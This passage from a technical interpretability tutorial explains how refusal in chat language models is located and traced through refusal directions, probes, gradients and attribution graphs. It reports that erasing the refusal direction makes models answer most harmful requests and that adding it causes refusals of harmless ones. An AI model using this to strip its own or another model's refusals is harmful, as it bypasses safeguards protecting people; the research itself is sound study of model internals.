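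Arditi and colleagues tested both predictions on 13 open chat models, from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters, in the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. To erase the direction, they took the output of every model component, at every layer and token, and subtracted its projection onto the direction. To add it, they changed the activations at only one layer. Erasing the direction made the models answer most harmful requests in a standard test set covering ten categories of harm, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests. For example, with the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list five books about machine learning on the grounds that the list might be unethical.

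Arditi and colleagues tested whether erasing the direction had merely stopped the models from producing phrases like "I cannot". They asked an edited model for such phrases in harmless contexts, and it could still write them. The direction therefore affects when a model refuses, rather than whether it can write those phrases.

These experiments support the bottleneck, but they don't settle what the direction represents. In the preview, Arditi and colleagues write that they call it the refusal direction for convenience, and that it may represent harm, danger, or something with no clear interpretation. Tracing can often proceed without settling this. Someone who wants to know why the model refused the request about the colleague's phone needs a number that the refusal depended on, and that number can be useful even if its name is wrong. The name matters when harmfulness and refusal don't occur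 together, as in the Vicuna jailbreaks.

*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* describes the mechanism that Arditi and colleagues' results suggest. In the early and middle layers, the model computes from the prompt whether to refuse. In the middle layers, it writes the result along the refusal direction, and attention heads spread that signal to many token positions. In the later layers, it reads the signal and generates a refusal if the signal is strong.

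On this picture, a trace from "I" has to pass back through the later layers, where the model is also choosing how to phrase the refusal. A trace from the direction starts before those layers and goes directly to the computation that led to refusing. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* therefore replaces the question of how the model decides to refuse with a more tractable one, how it generates the refusal direction. But if the picture is incomplete, and some refusals reach the output without passing through the direction, a trace from it will leave out their causes.

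The picture also shows why finding a direction is only a start. Erasing or adding the direction tests the middle step, but doesn't show how a model gets from the words "without her noticing" to a signal along the direction. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models* (2025) likewise finds that a direction alone gives limited insight into how refusal works, and looks for features of harm further upstream.

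### Difference in means

The simplest way to find a refusal direction is to run a model on harmful and harmless requests and compare the average activations. Let $x_i^\ell(p)$ be the activation at layer $\ell$ and token position $i$ on prompt $p$. The difference in means is

$$r_i^\ell = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{p \in H} x_i^\ell(p) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{p \in B} x_i^\ell(p),$$

where $H$ is the set of harmful requests and $B$ the set of harmless ones. Dividing by the length gives a unit vector, $\hat r = r / \lVert r \rVert$.

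Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the harmful requests give (3, 1) and (5, 3), while the harmless ones give (1, −1) and (1, −3). The averages are (4, 2) and (1, −2). Their difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives the direction (0.6, 0.8).

Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful requests from safety-testing datasets, such as AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The method can't separate refusal from anything else that differs between these collections. If the harmful requests were longer on average, or more often began with "Write a tutorial", the computed direction would reflect that too. The earlier prompts about bombs and pies control for this much better, but they cover only one type of refusal, and a direction computed from them might not apply to refusals over privacy.

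The labels are ambiguous because chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones. Comparing the two sets of requests therefore also largely compares refusing with answering. To separate harmfulness from refusal, a researcher needs cases such as harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

The position of the token also matters. Arditi and colleagues compared activations at the tokens that a chat template inserts between the end of the user's request and the start of the reply. Attention heads can bring information from the whole request to these tokens. The tokens are also identical in every prompt, so any difference between activations there must come from the rest of the prompt. The last of these tokens worked well for most models. For the two Llama 3 models, the token marking the end of the user's message worked best.

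Without using the labels, Arditi and colleagues also computed the first principal component, the direction along which the activations varied most. It alone separated harmful from harmless requests in the middle and later layers, and after a certain layer it coincided with the difference in means. So the difference between harmful and harmless requests is the largest source of variation in this mixture of prompts. This is expected when half the prompts are harmful, and it might not hold on ordinary conversations.

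### Choosing a layer and position

A model with 32 layers and five template tokens after the request gives 160 candidate directions. Arditi and colleagues chose among them by their effect on the model, using another 32 requests of each kind. They measured refusal by the total probability $P$ of a few tokens that commonly open the model's refusals, such as "I", converted to log-odds:

$$\text{refusal score} = \log \frac{P}{1-P}$$

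A probability of 0.9 gives a score of about 2.2, and 0.1 gives about −2.2. Among the candidates that met some further conditions, they picked the one whose removal lowered the score on harmful requests the most.

One condition was that adding the direction had to raise the average score on harmless requests above zero, which corresponds to a better than even chance of opening with a refusal token. A direction can fail this and still be necessary for refusing, for example if refusals also need some other signal. Another condition was that removing the direction should barely change the model's predictions on harmless requests, with a limit of 0.1 on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Without such a limit, a direction could be selected because removing it damaged the model so badly that it no longer produced coherent refusals.

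They also excluded directions from the last fifth of the layers. The output vector for "I" is itself a direction, and near the end of the model, removing a similar direction would lower the refusal score simply by making the model less likely to write "I". The search could then return a direction for a word instead of a direction for refusing. This exclusion is essential for attribution because the projection onto such a direction would nearly equal the logit of "I", and a trace from it would have all the drawbacks of a token target.

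The chosen layer varied a lot between models. It was layer 12 of 32 for Llama 3 8B, layer 21 of 80 for Llama 2 70B, and layer 62 of 80 for Qwen 72B. The Qwen layer is just inside the limit, so its direction may partly represent wording.

Refusal can also depend on layers after the one chosen for the trace. *Refusal is redundantly distributed, not localized*, a replication on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, computed a separate difference in means for each layer and removed each layer's direction at that layer. Leaving out layer 12 didn't change the result, although removing layer 12's direction everywhere was enough to suppress refusals. Layer 12 is thus a good place to measure the signal, but later layers carry it too, and a trace that starts at layer 12 misses anything they contribute.

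The direction is meant to be a better target than the token "I", but the probability of "I" is used to select it. A poor set of opening tokens could therefore lead to a poor choice of direction. The choice depends only partly on these tokens, because they just rank candidates that come from comparing prompts, and Arditi and colleagues judged the final choice on whole replies. Still, anyone who repeats the procedure on a model with varied refusals should check how well the opening tokens identify them, as one would for a token target.

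### Linear probes

The other common method is to train a linear probe to predict whether the model will refuse. Miao and colleagues do this for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They take 256 harmful and harmless requests from four public test sets, record the activation at the last position before the reply, and train one probe per layer.

Each probe is a logistic regression. The numbers in an activation have very different ranges, so they first rescale each one, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If $m$ holds the means and $S$ is a diagonal matrix of the standard deviations, the rescaled activation is $z = S^{-1}(x - m)$. The probe's estimate of the probability of refusal is

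$$p(\text{refuse}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta \cdot z + b)}},$$

and training adjusts the weights $\beta$ and the constant $b$ to give high probabilities to what the model actually did.

These weights apply to rescaled activations, while the model's components write to the residual stream on the original scale. Substituting for $z$ gives

$$\beta \cdot z = (S^{-1}\beta) \cdot x - (S^{-1}\beta) \cdot m,$$

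and the last term is the same for every prompt. The direction on the original scale is therefore

$$w = \frac{S^{-1}\beta}{\lVert S^{-1}\beta \rVert}.$$

For example, if one number in the activation has a standard deviation of 10 and a weight of 2, its weight on the original scale is 0.2 before the final normalisation. Using $\beta$ without the conversion would give that number ten times too much influence relative to one with a standard deviation of 1.

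Miao and colleagues choose the layer where the probe best separates refusals from compliance, rather than selecting a layer by the effect of removing the direction. A layer can be easy to read without having much influence on the reply, so they then test the direction by steering with it and compare the results with those for a random direction.

The test mostly succeeds on Llama. The model normally refused 17.2% of the harmless requests. Steering towards refusal raised this to 24.0%, whereas steering along a random direction lowered it to 15.6%. Steering away from refusal lowered it to 6.3%, compared with 11.5% for the random direction.

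On Qwen, the probe's direction changed the refusal rate no more than a random one did. Both raised it from the normal 6.3% to 8.9%. Reversing them should have lowered the rate, but it rose to 8.3% in both cases. The first-token score $M$ did respond more to the probe's direction (+0.41) than to the random one (+0.26), so checking only the first token would have given too favourable a result. Miao and colleagues conclude that the directions causally control refusal in both models, but for Qwen's single direction their numbers on complete replies don't support this. They report only one steering strength, and the differences amount to a handful of requests, so a stronger push might have worked.

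### Why the two methods can disagree

A probe and a difference in means can give different directions even on the same prompts with the same labels, because a probe also takes account of how activations vary within each group. When both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the weights that classify best are proportional to

$$\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0),$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average activations on refused and answered requests. Logistic regression approaches this given enough data. Difference in means leaves out $\Sigma^{-1}$.

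Suppose an activation has two numbers, and refused requests average 2 higher than other requests on the first and the same on the second. Within each group, both numbers have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, perhaps because both increase with the length of the request. The difference in means points along (1, 0). The best classifier's direction is about (0.78, −0.62), because subtracting some of the second number cancels much of the variation due to length. With sensible thresholds, the difference in means would misclassify about 16% of requests and the classifier about 5%.

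The classifier is clearly better for predicting refusals, but it could easily be worse for explaining them. If a component lowers the second number by 1, the classifier's direction gives it 0.62 of credit for pushing towards refusal, even though nothing in the example suggests that the second number affects refusing. The classifier uses that number only to correct its reading of the first. The difference in means gives the component no credit.

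Difference in means has the opposite weakness. If refused requests happened to be longer, the average difference would include length, and every component that encodes length would get some credit for the refusal. A probe might learn to ignore length if the training prompts included long requests that the model answered.

Probes also need more care with small samples. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, so a linear classifier can almost always fit 256 training prompts perfectly, even if the labels are random. A probe's score on its training prompts therefore means little. Many different weight vectors fit equally well, and the training settings partly determine which one the probe learns. Averages are more stable, and Arditi and colleagues still got good results with far fewer prompts than they normally used.

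Arditi and colleagues refer readers to Marks and Tegmark on which method finds directions with more influence on the model. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark compared the methods on true and false statements and reported that differences in means were more causally involved in the models' outputs than the directions from other probes. Their comparison didn't cover refusal and used older models, so it is a reason to try difference in means first rather than a general rule. It takes little compute to find a refusal direction with a probe as well, steer with both directions, and see which has the larger effect on complete replies.

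### Probe readouts as an open question

Tracing from a direction was a fairly new idea in 2025. Arditi and colleagues had already measured how much each attention head contributed to the projection onto the refusal direction, and *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* had used the projection's gradient to search for earlier features, but neither had built an attribution graph. In an August 2025 joint review by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind, Lindsey and colleagues listed as an open question what one could learn from graphs that target "readouts of linear probes, or the activation of specific features" instead of logits.

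They didn't say that nobody had tried it. A projection is as easy to trace as a logit, so the harder part was probably showing that the model uses what the probe measures. Lindsey and colleagues separately ask whether researchers could automate testing many probes across layers and token positions, which would at least speed up the search for candidates. Palit and colleagues took up the question about targets in 2026.

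## How to calculate what pushed the model along a direction

A projection is a single number, measured at one layer and one token of one prompt. Suppose the model refused the request about the colleague's phone, and its activation at the last token before the reply had a projection of 4.3 onto the refusal direction. Attribution divides that 4.3 among earlier parts of the computation.

Direct projection takes the least computation, but it identifies only the components that wrote along the direction themselves. Gradients also identify whatever influenced those components. An attribution graph maps the steps in between as well, but it needs a transcoder and much more computation.

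In the formulas below, $\hat r$ is the direction and $x^*$ is the activation at the layer and token where the researcher measures the projection (the target layer and target token). The number to explain is this projection, $P = \hat r \cdot x^*$.

### Direct projection

The residual stream is a sum, so if $o_c$ is the vector that component $c$ added at the target token, then

$$P = \hat r \cdot \sum_c o_c = \sum_c \hat r \cdot o_c,$$

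and each term is the share of one component. With the direction (0.6, 0.8) and only four components before the target layer, the calculation might look like this:

| Component | Output | Share of the projection |
|---|---|---|
| Starting activation | (1, 0) | 0.6 + 0 = 0.6 |
| Attention, first layer | (2, 1) | 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 |
| MLP, first layer | (−1, 0.5) | −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2 |
| Attention, second layer | (0.5, 2) | 0.3 + 1.6 = 1.9 |
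| Total | (2.5, 3.5) | 4.3 |

The two attention layers account for nearly all of the projection, and the MLP layer pushed slightly against it. Nothing here is approximate, provided that $o_c$ is exactly what went into the sum. (Some models, such as Gemma 2, rescale a layer's output before adding it, so the researcher has to save the rescaled version.)

One run of the model gives every share. For a direction at the input of layer 15, counting from zero, there are 31 components: the starting activation, plus an attention layer and an MLP layer for each of the 15 layers before it. A researcher can also divide the shares more finely, because an attention layer's output is a sum over its heads, and a head's output is a sum over the tokens it reads from:

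$$\hat r \cdot o_h = \sum_j A_j^h \; \hat r \cdot W_{OV}^h \tilde x_j$$

Here $A_j^h$ is how much head $h$ attends to token $j$, $\tilde x_j$ is the rescaled activation at that token, and $W_{OV}^h$ is a fixed matrix that turns what the head reads into what it writes. If most of a head's share comes from the tokens of "without her noticing", the head was probably carrying information about secrecy. This is only a hint, because by the middle layers the activation at one token also contains information from earlier tokens.

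#### Compared with what?

One problem with dividing up the 4.3 is that a projection of zero has no special meaning. Suppose the same model answers the request when the colleague has given permission, and the projection is 3.1. Most of the 4.3 then has little to do with refusing, and the component with the largest share may write the same vector on every prompt. Tracing from a logit has a similar problem, which researchers handle by subtracting the average output vector. With a direction, they can calculate each component's share on both prompts and subtract one from the other, which leaves a difference of 1.2 to explain.

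Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, do this with averages. They start from the difference in means $r$ between harmful and harmless requests, without scaling it to length one. For each component they calculate the same difference, $r_c$, on that component's output alone. Its share is

$$\alpha_c = \frac{r_c \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}.$$

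The shares add up to 1 because the $r_c$ add up to $r$, which makes the numerators add up to $r \cdot r$, the squared length in the denominator. For example, if $r$ is (3, 4), the squared length is 25. An attention layer with a difference of (2, 1) has a share of 10/25 = 0.40, an MLP layer with (1, 3.5) has 17/25 = 0.68, and another MLP layer with (0, −0.5) has −2/25 = −0.08. The starting activation has a share of 0 when the target token belongs to the chat template, because that token is the same in every prompt.

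These shares describe how the direction arises on average, not why the model refused a particular request. To study a single prompt, a researcher can replace $r_c$ with the component's output on that prompt minus its average output on harmless requests. The shares then add up to 1 only if the prompt's activation lies as far along the direction as the average for harmful requests. If they added up to 0.4, the direction would probably be a poor explanation of the model's refusal.

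A component may contribute to refusal even when its share is negative, although a negative share suggests the opposite. Siu and colleagues found two MLP layers with negative shares in Qwen3-4B. When they suppressed refusals by removing the direction from a chosen set of components, leaving either layer out of the set lowered the fraction of harmful requests that got a harmful reply by about 0.1. One possible explanation is that $\alpha_c$ compares harmful requests with harmless ones. If a layer's projection averages 2 on harmful requests and 3 on harmless ones, its share is negative, but removing its output along the direction still takes an average of 2 off the projection on harmful requests. Another possible explanation is that they calculated the shares at one token but removed the direction at every token.

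A component's share of the projection can also differ from its share of the effect on the reply. In the four models, the chosen sets of components accounted for only 50–63% of the refusal direction, but editing just those components reproduced most or all of the effect of editing the residual stream.

The main limitation of direct projection is that it only measures components that wrote to the target token. Suppose an early MLP layer detects secrecy at the word "noticing", and an attention head in layer 11 carries this information to the end of the prompt, where it adds to the refusal direction. Direct projection attributes this contribution entirely to the head, even though the head depended on the MLP layer's output. Knowing which head wrote the signal may help someone edit the model, but it does little to explain the refusal to a user.

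### Gradients

To credit the early MLP layer, a researcher needs to know how the projection would change if that layer's output changed. Let $a$ be the activation at some earlier layer and token. The gradient

$$g = \nabla_a P$$

gives the rate at which $P$ changes with each number in $a$, through every route from there to the target. This includes changes to what later heads attend to, which attribution graphs usually leave out. One forward pass and one backward pass give the gradient at every earlier layer and token.

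The gradient is a list of thousands of numbers that nobody can interpret directly, so the researcher takes its dot product with vectors that do have an interpretation, such as the vectors $d_i$ of sparse autoencoder features:

$$s_i = g \cdot d_i$$

If the gradient is (0.4, 1.1) and the vector for a secrecy feature is (0.2, 0.9), the score is 0.08 + 0.99 = 1.07. Adding one more unit of the feature would therefore raise the projection by about 1.07. If the feature is active at $f_i = 2$ on this prompt, its contribution is

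$$f_i \, s_i = 2 \times 1.07 = 2.14,$$

which estimates how far the projection would fall if the researcher removed the feature.

#### Sensitivity and contribution

The score without the activation, $s_i$, ranks features by how much they would change the decision. The score with it, $f_i s_i$, estimates how much they did contribute. These invented numbers for the phone request show how far the two can differ:

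| Feature | Sensitivity $s_i$ | Activation $f_i$ | Contribution $f_i s_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 1.07 | 2 | 2.14 |
| Private messages | 0.3 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Weapons | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Permission | −1.8 | 0 | 0 |

Weapons have the highest sensitivity, though the request doesn't involve any. Explaining to a user why the model refused requires the contributions, and secrecy has the largest. Permission contributed nothing because it was absent, but its large negative sensitivity is more useful to a user who wants to know what would have made the model answer.

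*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* uses sensitivity, with the projection at layer 15 of Gemma-2-2b-it and the gradient at layer 5. Sensitivity suited the prompts because the model answered all of them, and the aim was to find what could have made it refuse. For a prompt that asked for a strategy for hugging a person, the feature with the highest score was for sexual content. This doesn't show that the model represented the request as sexual, since a feature can have high sensitivity while inactive. The write-up credits the idea to Batson and colleagues at Anthropic, who did multiply by the activation. They looked for features that link athletes to their sports, using the gradient of the difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect answers.

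Sensitivities are measured per unit of activation, so they are hard to compare across features. A feature that often reaches 60 can move the projection much further than one with the same sensitivity that never exceeds 3. Multiplying each sensitivity by the feature's usual maximum would give a fairer ranking of what could change the decision. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* accounts for activation size only when it tests features by steering, generally adding each one at its maximum recorded activation. In those tests, the projection peaked at steering strengths of about 10 to 30, around that maximum. Past the peak, stronger steering lowered the projection, so a straight-line estimate would have the wrong sign.

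The researchers also added up each feature's sensitivities over all the tokens in the prompt. This gives a short list, but a feature that scores +2 at "noticing" and −2 at "colleague" would be missing from it because its scores cancel out. Keeping the scores for separate tokens takes no extra computation and also shows which part of the request matters. The researchers say they chose layer 5 arbitrarily, so it would be sensible to repeat the calculation at a few layers and see whether the same features come up.

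#### Saturation

A gradient measures the slope at the prompt as it stands, and the slope may be flat when the model is already refusing firmly. Take the version of the phone request with two objectionable parts, the secrecy and the plan to post the messages online. Suppose a feature for secrecy is active at 3 and a feature for posting is active at 1, and the projection rises with their sum until it levels off at 4:

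$$P = \min\big(4,\; 2(f_1 + f_2)\big) = \min(4, 8) = 4$$

Making either feature slightly weaker doesn't change the projection, so the gradient is zero and both features get a contribution of zero. But removing both would lower the projection from 4 to 0. This problem is called saturation.

Ablating one feature at a time does better here, but the measured effects don't add up to the 4 that the features produced together. Removing secrecy lowers the projection from 4 to 2, an effect of 2, and removing posting leaves it at 4, an effect of 0.

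Integrated gradients, a method researchers also use to divide credit among the words of a prompt, can divide all of the credit among the features. Each feature's contribution is its change from the baseline times the average slope along the path. If both features start at zero and rise together, the slope is 2 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so it averages 1. Secrecy then contributes 3 and posting contributes 1, which add up to 4. In practice, a computer approximates the average slope by taking the gradient at several points along the path, so using 20 points takes about 20 times as much computation as a single gradient.

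The calculated contributions depend on the baseline. Setting every feature to zero puts the model in a state that no real text would produce, and its behaviour there may not mean much. Starting from the activations on the permitted version of the request is usually better, because the contributions then add up to the difference between the two requests' projections onto the direction. But this requires prompts whose tokens line up, and the activations interpolated between the two prompts still don't correspond to any text.

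*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* suggests, without testing it, that saturation may weaken the gradient on prompts the model already refuses, and leaves those prompts for future work. If this is right, a plain gradient works best on borderline requests that the model answered, and worst on the refusals that people most want explained. An easy check is to ablate a few features on a refused prompt and compare the effects with the gradient's estimates.

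A path can also run over the strength of an intervention. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studies how a concept vector that researchers inject into a model influences the model's decision about whether it detects one. For each feature $i$ with activation $A_i$, the method combines how fast the injection changes the feature with how fast the feature changes the target $L$. It integrates over the injection's strength $t$, from zero up to the full strength $s$. By the chain rule, the feature's score is

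$$C_i = \int_0^s \frac{\partial L}{\partial A_i}\,\frac{\partial A_i}{\partial t}\; dt.$$

This method traces a vector's effects forwards, not its causes backwards. For refusals, it could show how a signal along the refusal direction turns into the words of a refusal. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), which studies steering models towards and away from refusal, also uses integrated gradients, but scores the connections between components instead of the components themselves.

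Even integrated gradients give only a ranked list of features. The list might include features for secrecy, privacy and harmful requests in general without showing that the first two contribute to the third.

### An attribution graph that starts from a direction

An attribution graph shows those connections. The construction is the same as for an output token, and only the target changes. Where a token graph starts from $(u_t - \bar u) \cdot \tilde x$, after the last layer, this one starts from $\hat r \cdot x^*$. A feature's direct contribution is

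$$A_{i \to P} = f_i \; \hat r \cdot J_i d_i,$$

where $J_i$ is the matrix that carries a vector from the place where feature $i$ writes to the target layer and token. It includes routes through attention heads but not through MLP layers, because the features in those layers have nodes of their own.

Features after the target layer can't contribute, and with a cross-layer transcoder, only what a feature adds before the target counts.

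*What Drives Representation Steering?* shows what one attention head does to a vector on the way. If a researcher adds the same vector $s$ to every token, the head writes an extra

$$W_{OV}^h (\gamma \odot s),$$

apart from a scaling that depends on the prompt. Here $\gamma$ is a fixed list of weights that the model applies, number by number, when it rescales activations. The formula doesn't involve where the head attends, because its attention weights add up to 1 and every token has received the same vector. (Adding the vector can also change the attention patterns, which is a separate effect.) Putting a feature's vector $d_i$ in place of $s$ and taking the dot product with $\hat r$ shows whether a head tends to turn that feature into a refusal signal. A researcher can calculate this for all the heads and features without running the model on a single prompt. Whether it happens on a given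 prompt still depends on the feature being active and the head attending to it.

#### Choosing the layer

Someone tracing back from a direction has to choose a position and a layer, both of which are already fixed for an output token. Palit and colleagues train a probe at every layer and build their graphs at what they call the belief point, the layer where the average score on positive examples rises most from one layer to the next. In Gemma 2 2B, this was layer 22 for toxicity and layer 14 for truthfulness.

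This rule doesn't test what the model uses. Activations tend to get longer in later layers, so a score could jump without the concept becoming any clearer. Layer 22 is also in the last fifth of the model's 26 layers. Arditi and colleagues excluded the last fifth of layers from their search because directions there may stand for words. In a small Llama model, the belief point for truthfulness was layer 1, which leaves very little computation to trace. For refusals, it seems safer to choose the layer by steering and ablation, as Arditi and colleagues did, and perhaps to build a second graph at a neighbouring layer to see how much the graph changes.

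Palit and colleagues also made each direction perpendicular to the ones before it. This keeps one concept's graph from partly explaining another, but the adjusted direction is not exactly the one the probe learned, and it depends on the order in which the researcher lists the concepts. Anyone who does this with a refusal direction should repeat the steering tests on the adjusted version.

#### Tracing intermediate features

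Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, started in the middle of a model, using transcoders and sparse autoencoders to trace single features of GPT-2 Small back to their causes. Their score is also activation times gradient. They proved that, with the attention patterns frozen, the scores of the nodes where the tracing ends add up to the target feature's activation. The same holds for a projection onto a direction, since it is a linear function of the features before it.

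One of their targets was a feature that fires on text inside square brackets. On a string with nested brackets, an earlier feature for opening brackets contributed 104% of the target's activation at one token and 314% at a later one. These shares exceed 100% because a feature for closing brackets contributed negatively. The same could happen with a refusal if features for a legitimate purpose offset much of the contribution from features for harm. Reporting only the positive contributions would then be misleading.

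Ge and colleagues also had a way round frozen attention. Before a head decides how much to attend from one token to another, it computes a score for the pair, and that score is another number that a researcher can divide up:

$$\text{score}^h_{ij} = \sum_{p,q} f_{i,p}\, f_{j,q} \; d_p^\top (W_Q^h)^\top W_K^h \, d_q$$

Each term belongs to a pair of features, $p$ at the token that attends and $q$ at the token it attends to, and $W_Q^h$ and $W_K^h$ are fixed matrices of the head. This breakdown has been used to explain how GPT-2 completed a repeated "WebM". A feature for "Web" at the current token matched a feature at the earlier "M" that marks the previous token as "Web", so the head attended to that "M" and copied it. For the phone request, a researcher could look at the head that carries secrecy to the end of the prompt and find which pairs of features made it attend to "noticing". The drawback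 is the number of terms, since 100 active features at each token already make 10,000 pairs.

#### Custom targets in circuit-tracer

Researchers can do this tracing with *circuit-tracer*, a software library by Hanna, Piotrowski, Lindsey and Ameisen (2025) that builds attribution graphs for open models, instead of writing their own code. By default, it starts from the most likely next tokens, using enough to cover 95% of the probability, up to ten tokens. A user can have it start from a direction instead.

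The documentation doesn't specify whether a direction can apply to a middle layer or only to the final activation, which produces the logits. This matters for refusals because a direction found at layer 15 may mean something different after layer 26. Anyone who plans to use the feature should check the code first.

The choice of model may be a bigger obstacle, because a refusal graph needs a chat model with transcoders that contain refusal features. The library supports Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B, GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen-3 models up to 14B, and Gemma 3 models from 270M to 27B. Gemma 3 has transcoders for its chat versions, but they run only on a slower, experimental backend. One notebook studies the chat version of Gemma 2 2B with transcoders trained on the base version. This is risky for refusals, because Lindsey and colleagues found that transcoders trained only on pretraining text contained very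 few refusal features. Much of the computation behind a refusal might therefore end up in error nodes.

You can compute graphs for a small model, Gemma 2 2B, on the free graphics processors (GPUs) that Google offers through Colab, which have 15 GB of memory. Hanna and Ameisen needed at least 40 GB for their experiments on Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. Those experiments take about a day on a single H200, a data-centre GPU. Hanna and Ameisen recommend 3 TB of disk space, mostly because the features and graphs are large.

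#### Direct effects and total effects

An edge in the graph measures a direct effect. A feature's total effect can be very different, because changing the feature also changes the attention patterns and later features. Hanna and Ameisen repeated their interventions on the features for planned words such as "accountant" while holding all other features fixed. The effects on the choice between "a" and "an" were much weaker, and strengthening the planning features did harm about as often as it helped. The planning features worked partly through later features for writing "a" or "an".

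A researcher should therefore hold the other features fixed when checking an edge, but let everything respond when testing whether secrecy mattered for the refusal. A failed intervention of one kind isn't evidence against a claim that the other kind tests.

### From contrasting prompts to a causal check

A researcher could combine these calculations as follows to explain the refusal about the phone. The steps that take the least compute come first, and they may be enough.

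1. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in what might matter, such as reading the messages secretly and reading them with permission. Run the model and label each pair by whether the model refused, not by how harmful the request looks. Set some pairs aside for the last step.
2. Calculate a direction from the refused and answered prompts at several layers and template tokens. Choose one by adding and removing it and reading complete replies, with a random direction of the same length for comparison.
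3. Measure the projection on the refused request and on its permitted partner. If the two are nearly the same, the direction doesn't explain why the model treated them differently, and tracing from it would be a waste of time. Try another layer, or start from a token instead.
4. Calculate the direct share of every attention head and MLP layer on both prompts and subtract. Note which heads have the largest differences and which tokens they read from.
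5. Take the gradient of the projection at a few earlier layers, and rank the features at each token by contribution. Ablate some of the top ones. If the real effects are much larger than the estimates, the projection is probably saturated, so use integrated gradients with the permitted request as the baseline.
6. If a suitable transcoder exists, build an attribution graph from the direction. Check how much of the projection traces back to error nodes, and set aside features that contribute just as much on the permitted request.
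7. Test the leading features in the original model, as a group as well as singly, because other components may make up for the loss of one. To change feature activations from $z$ to $z'$, add $W_{\text{dec}}(z' - z)$ to the output of the MLP layer, where the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the features' vectors. Remove the features on the refused request and add them on the permitted one. Do the same with randomly chosen active features, since Hanna and Ameisen found that even zeroing random features sometimes did harm.
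8. Record both the projection and the whole reply. If the projection doesn't fall when the features go, the attribution was wrong. If it falls and the model still refuses, the attribution may be right about the direction, but the refusal has another route to the output.
9. Repeat the interventions on the pairs set aside at the start, without choosing new features. If they work only on the phone request, they explain that refusal and perhaps no others.

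## The case against treating one direction as the decision

The calculations so far assume that one direction represents the decision to refuse. If the direction also represents something else, the attribution gives credit to the causes of that too. Suppose a refusal direction is a mixture of a part for refusing, $c$, and a part for the tone of the reply, $s$, where $c$ and $s$ are perpendicular unit vectors:

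$$\hat r = 0.8\,c + 0.6\,s$$

A projection is a dot product, so each feature's contribution along $\hat r$ is 0.8 times its contribution along $c$ plus 0.6 times its contribution along $s$. A secrecy feature that contributes 2 along $c$ and nothing along $s$ scores 1.6, while a formal-language feature that contributes nothing along $c$ and 3 along $s$ scores 1.8. The attribution would rank the formal-language feature as the main cause of the refusal, even though that feature had no effect on refusing.

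A single refusal direction may capture only part of the decision to refuse, or mix it with other things. Different kinds of refusal may have different directions, and the signal may be spread across the model. The direction may also represent a style of reply, or track how harmful a request seems rather than whether the model will refuse it.

### Different refusals, different directions

A model may refuse because a request is dangerous, because it can't do what the user wants, or because the request is unclear. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares such refusals in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Its 11 categories include hate speech, help with crimes, requests that treat the model as a person, incomplete requests, and harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. For each category, the researchers calculated the difference in mean activations between 32 prompts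 of that kind and 32 ordinary ones.

Cosine similarity, the dot product of two unit vectors, is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Gemma, the directions for most pairs of categories had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, which puts them roughly 53 to 66 degrees apart, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. Directions calculated from separate samples of the same category typically had a similarity of at least 0.95, so sampling noise doesn't explain the differences between categories. The directions for the safety categories were more similar to one another than to those for unclear or impossible requests.

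Despite these differences, steering along the directions had similar effects. On a test set of 200 prompts, the unsteered models refused half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones. Steering Gemma along any of the 11 directions raised both refusal rates to at least 92%. Most directions did the same in the other two models, although the one for incomplete requests left Qwen's rates at about 50%. The researchers conclude that the directions act as a single control knob for refusing.

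That conclusion is less secure than it sounds, because differences between directions are hard to see when the model refuses nearly everything. The researchers do report a similar trade-off at lower steering strengths, though the non-safety directions take effect a little more gradually. Steering with randomly chosen sparse autoencoder features was also much less effective than steering with refusal features.

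The directions did change the reasons the models gave for refusing. When the researchers steered Gemma along the direction for requests that treat it as a person, it cited the limits of an AI in all of its refusals. When they steered it along the direction for incomplete requests, it treated the request as unclear in 76% of its refusals. In one example, a model steered this way answered a question about stealing from an old lady with "I can't understand what you're saying". The pattern was weaker in Llama, where several non-safety directions mostly produced refusals on safety grounds.

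Removing directions had different effects from adding them. Removing the general safety direction stopped only 1.8% of refusals in Gemma, 12.5% in Qwen and 14.1% in Llama. But removing a direction calculated from a mixture of all 11 categories stopped 81.1%, 87.1% and 69.5% in the same models. Averaging over many categories keeps what they share and dilutes what is specific to each, so the second result is good evidence for a common component.

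The low figures for the safety direction are puzzling, though, because Arditi and colleagues suppressed most harmful-request refusals with a single direction in the same Llama model. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* also says that removing the safety direction makes refusals in the safety categories collapse and leaves refusal rates of about 0.3 to 0.5 in the non-safety categories. The pool behind the low figures may contain many non-safety refusals, but that would hardly explain a figure of 1.8%. Still, it seems safe to conclude that some refusals don't depend on the safety direction.

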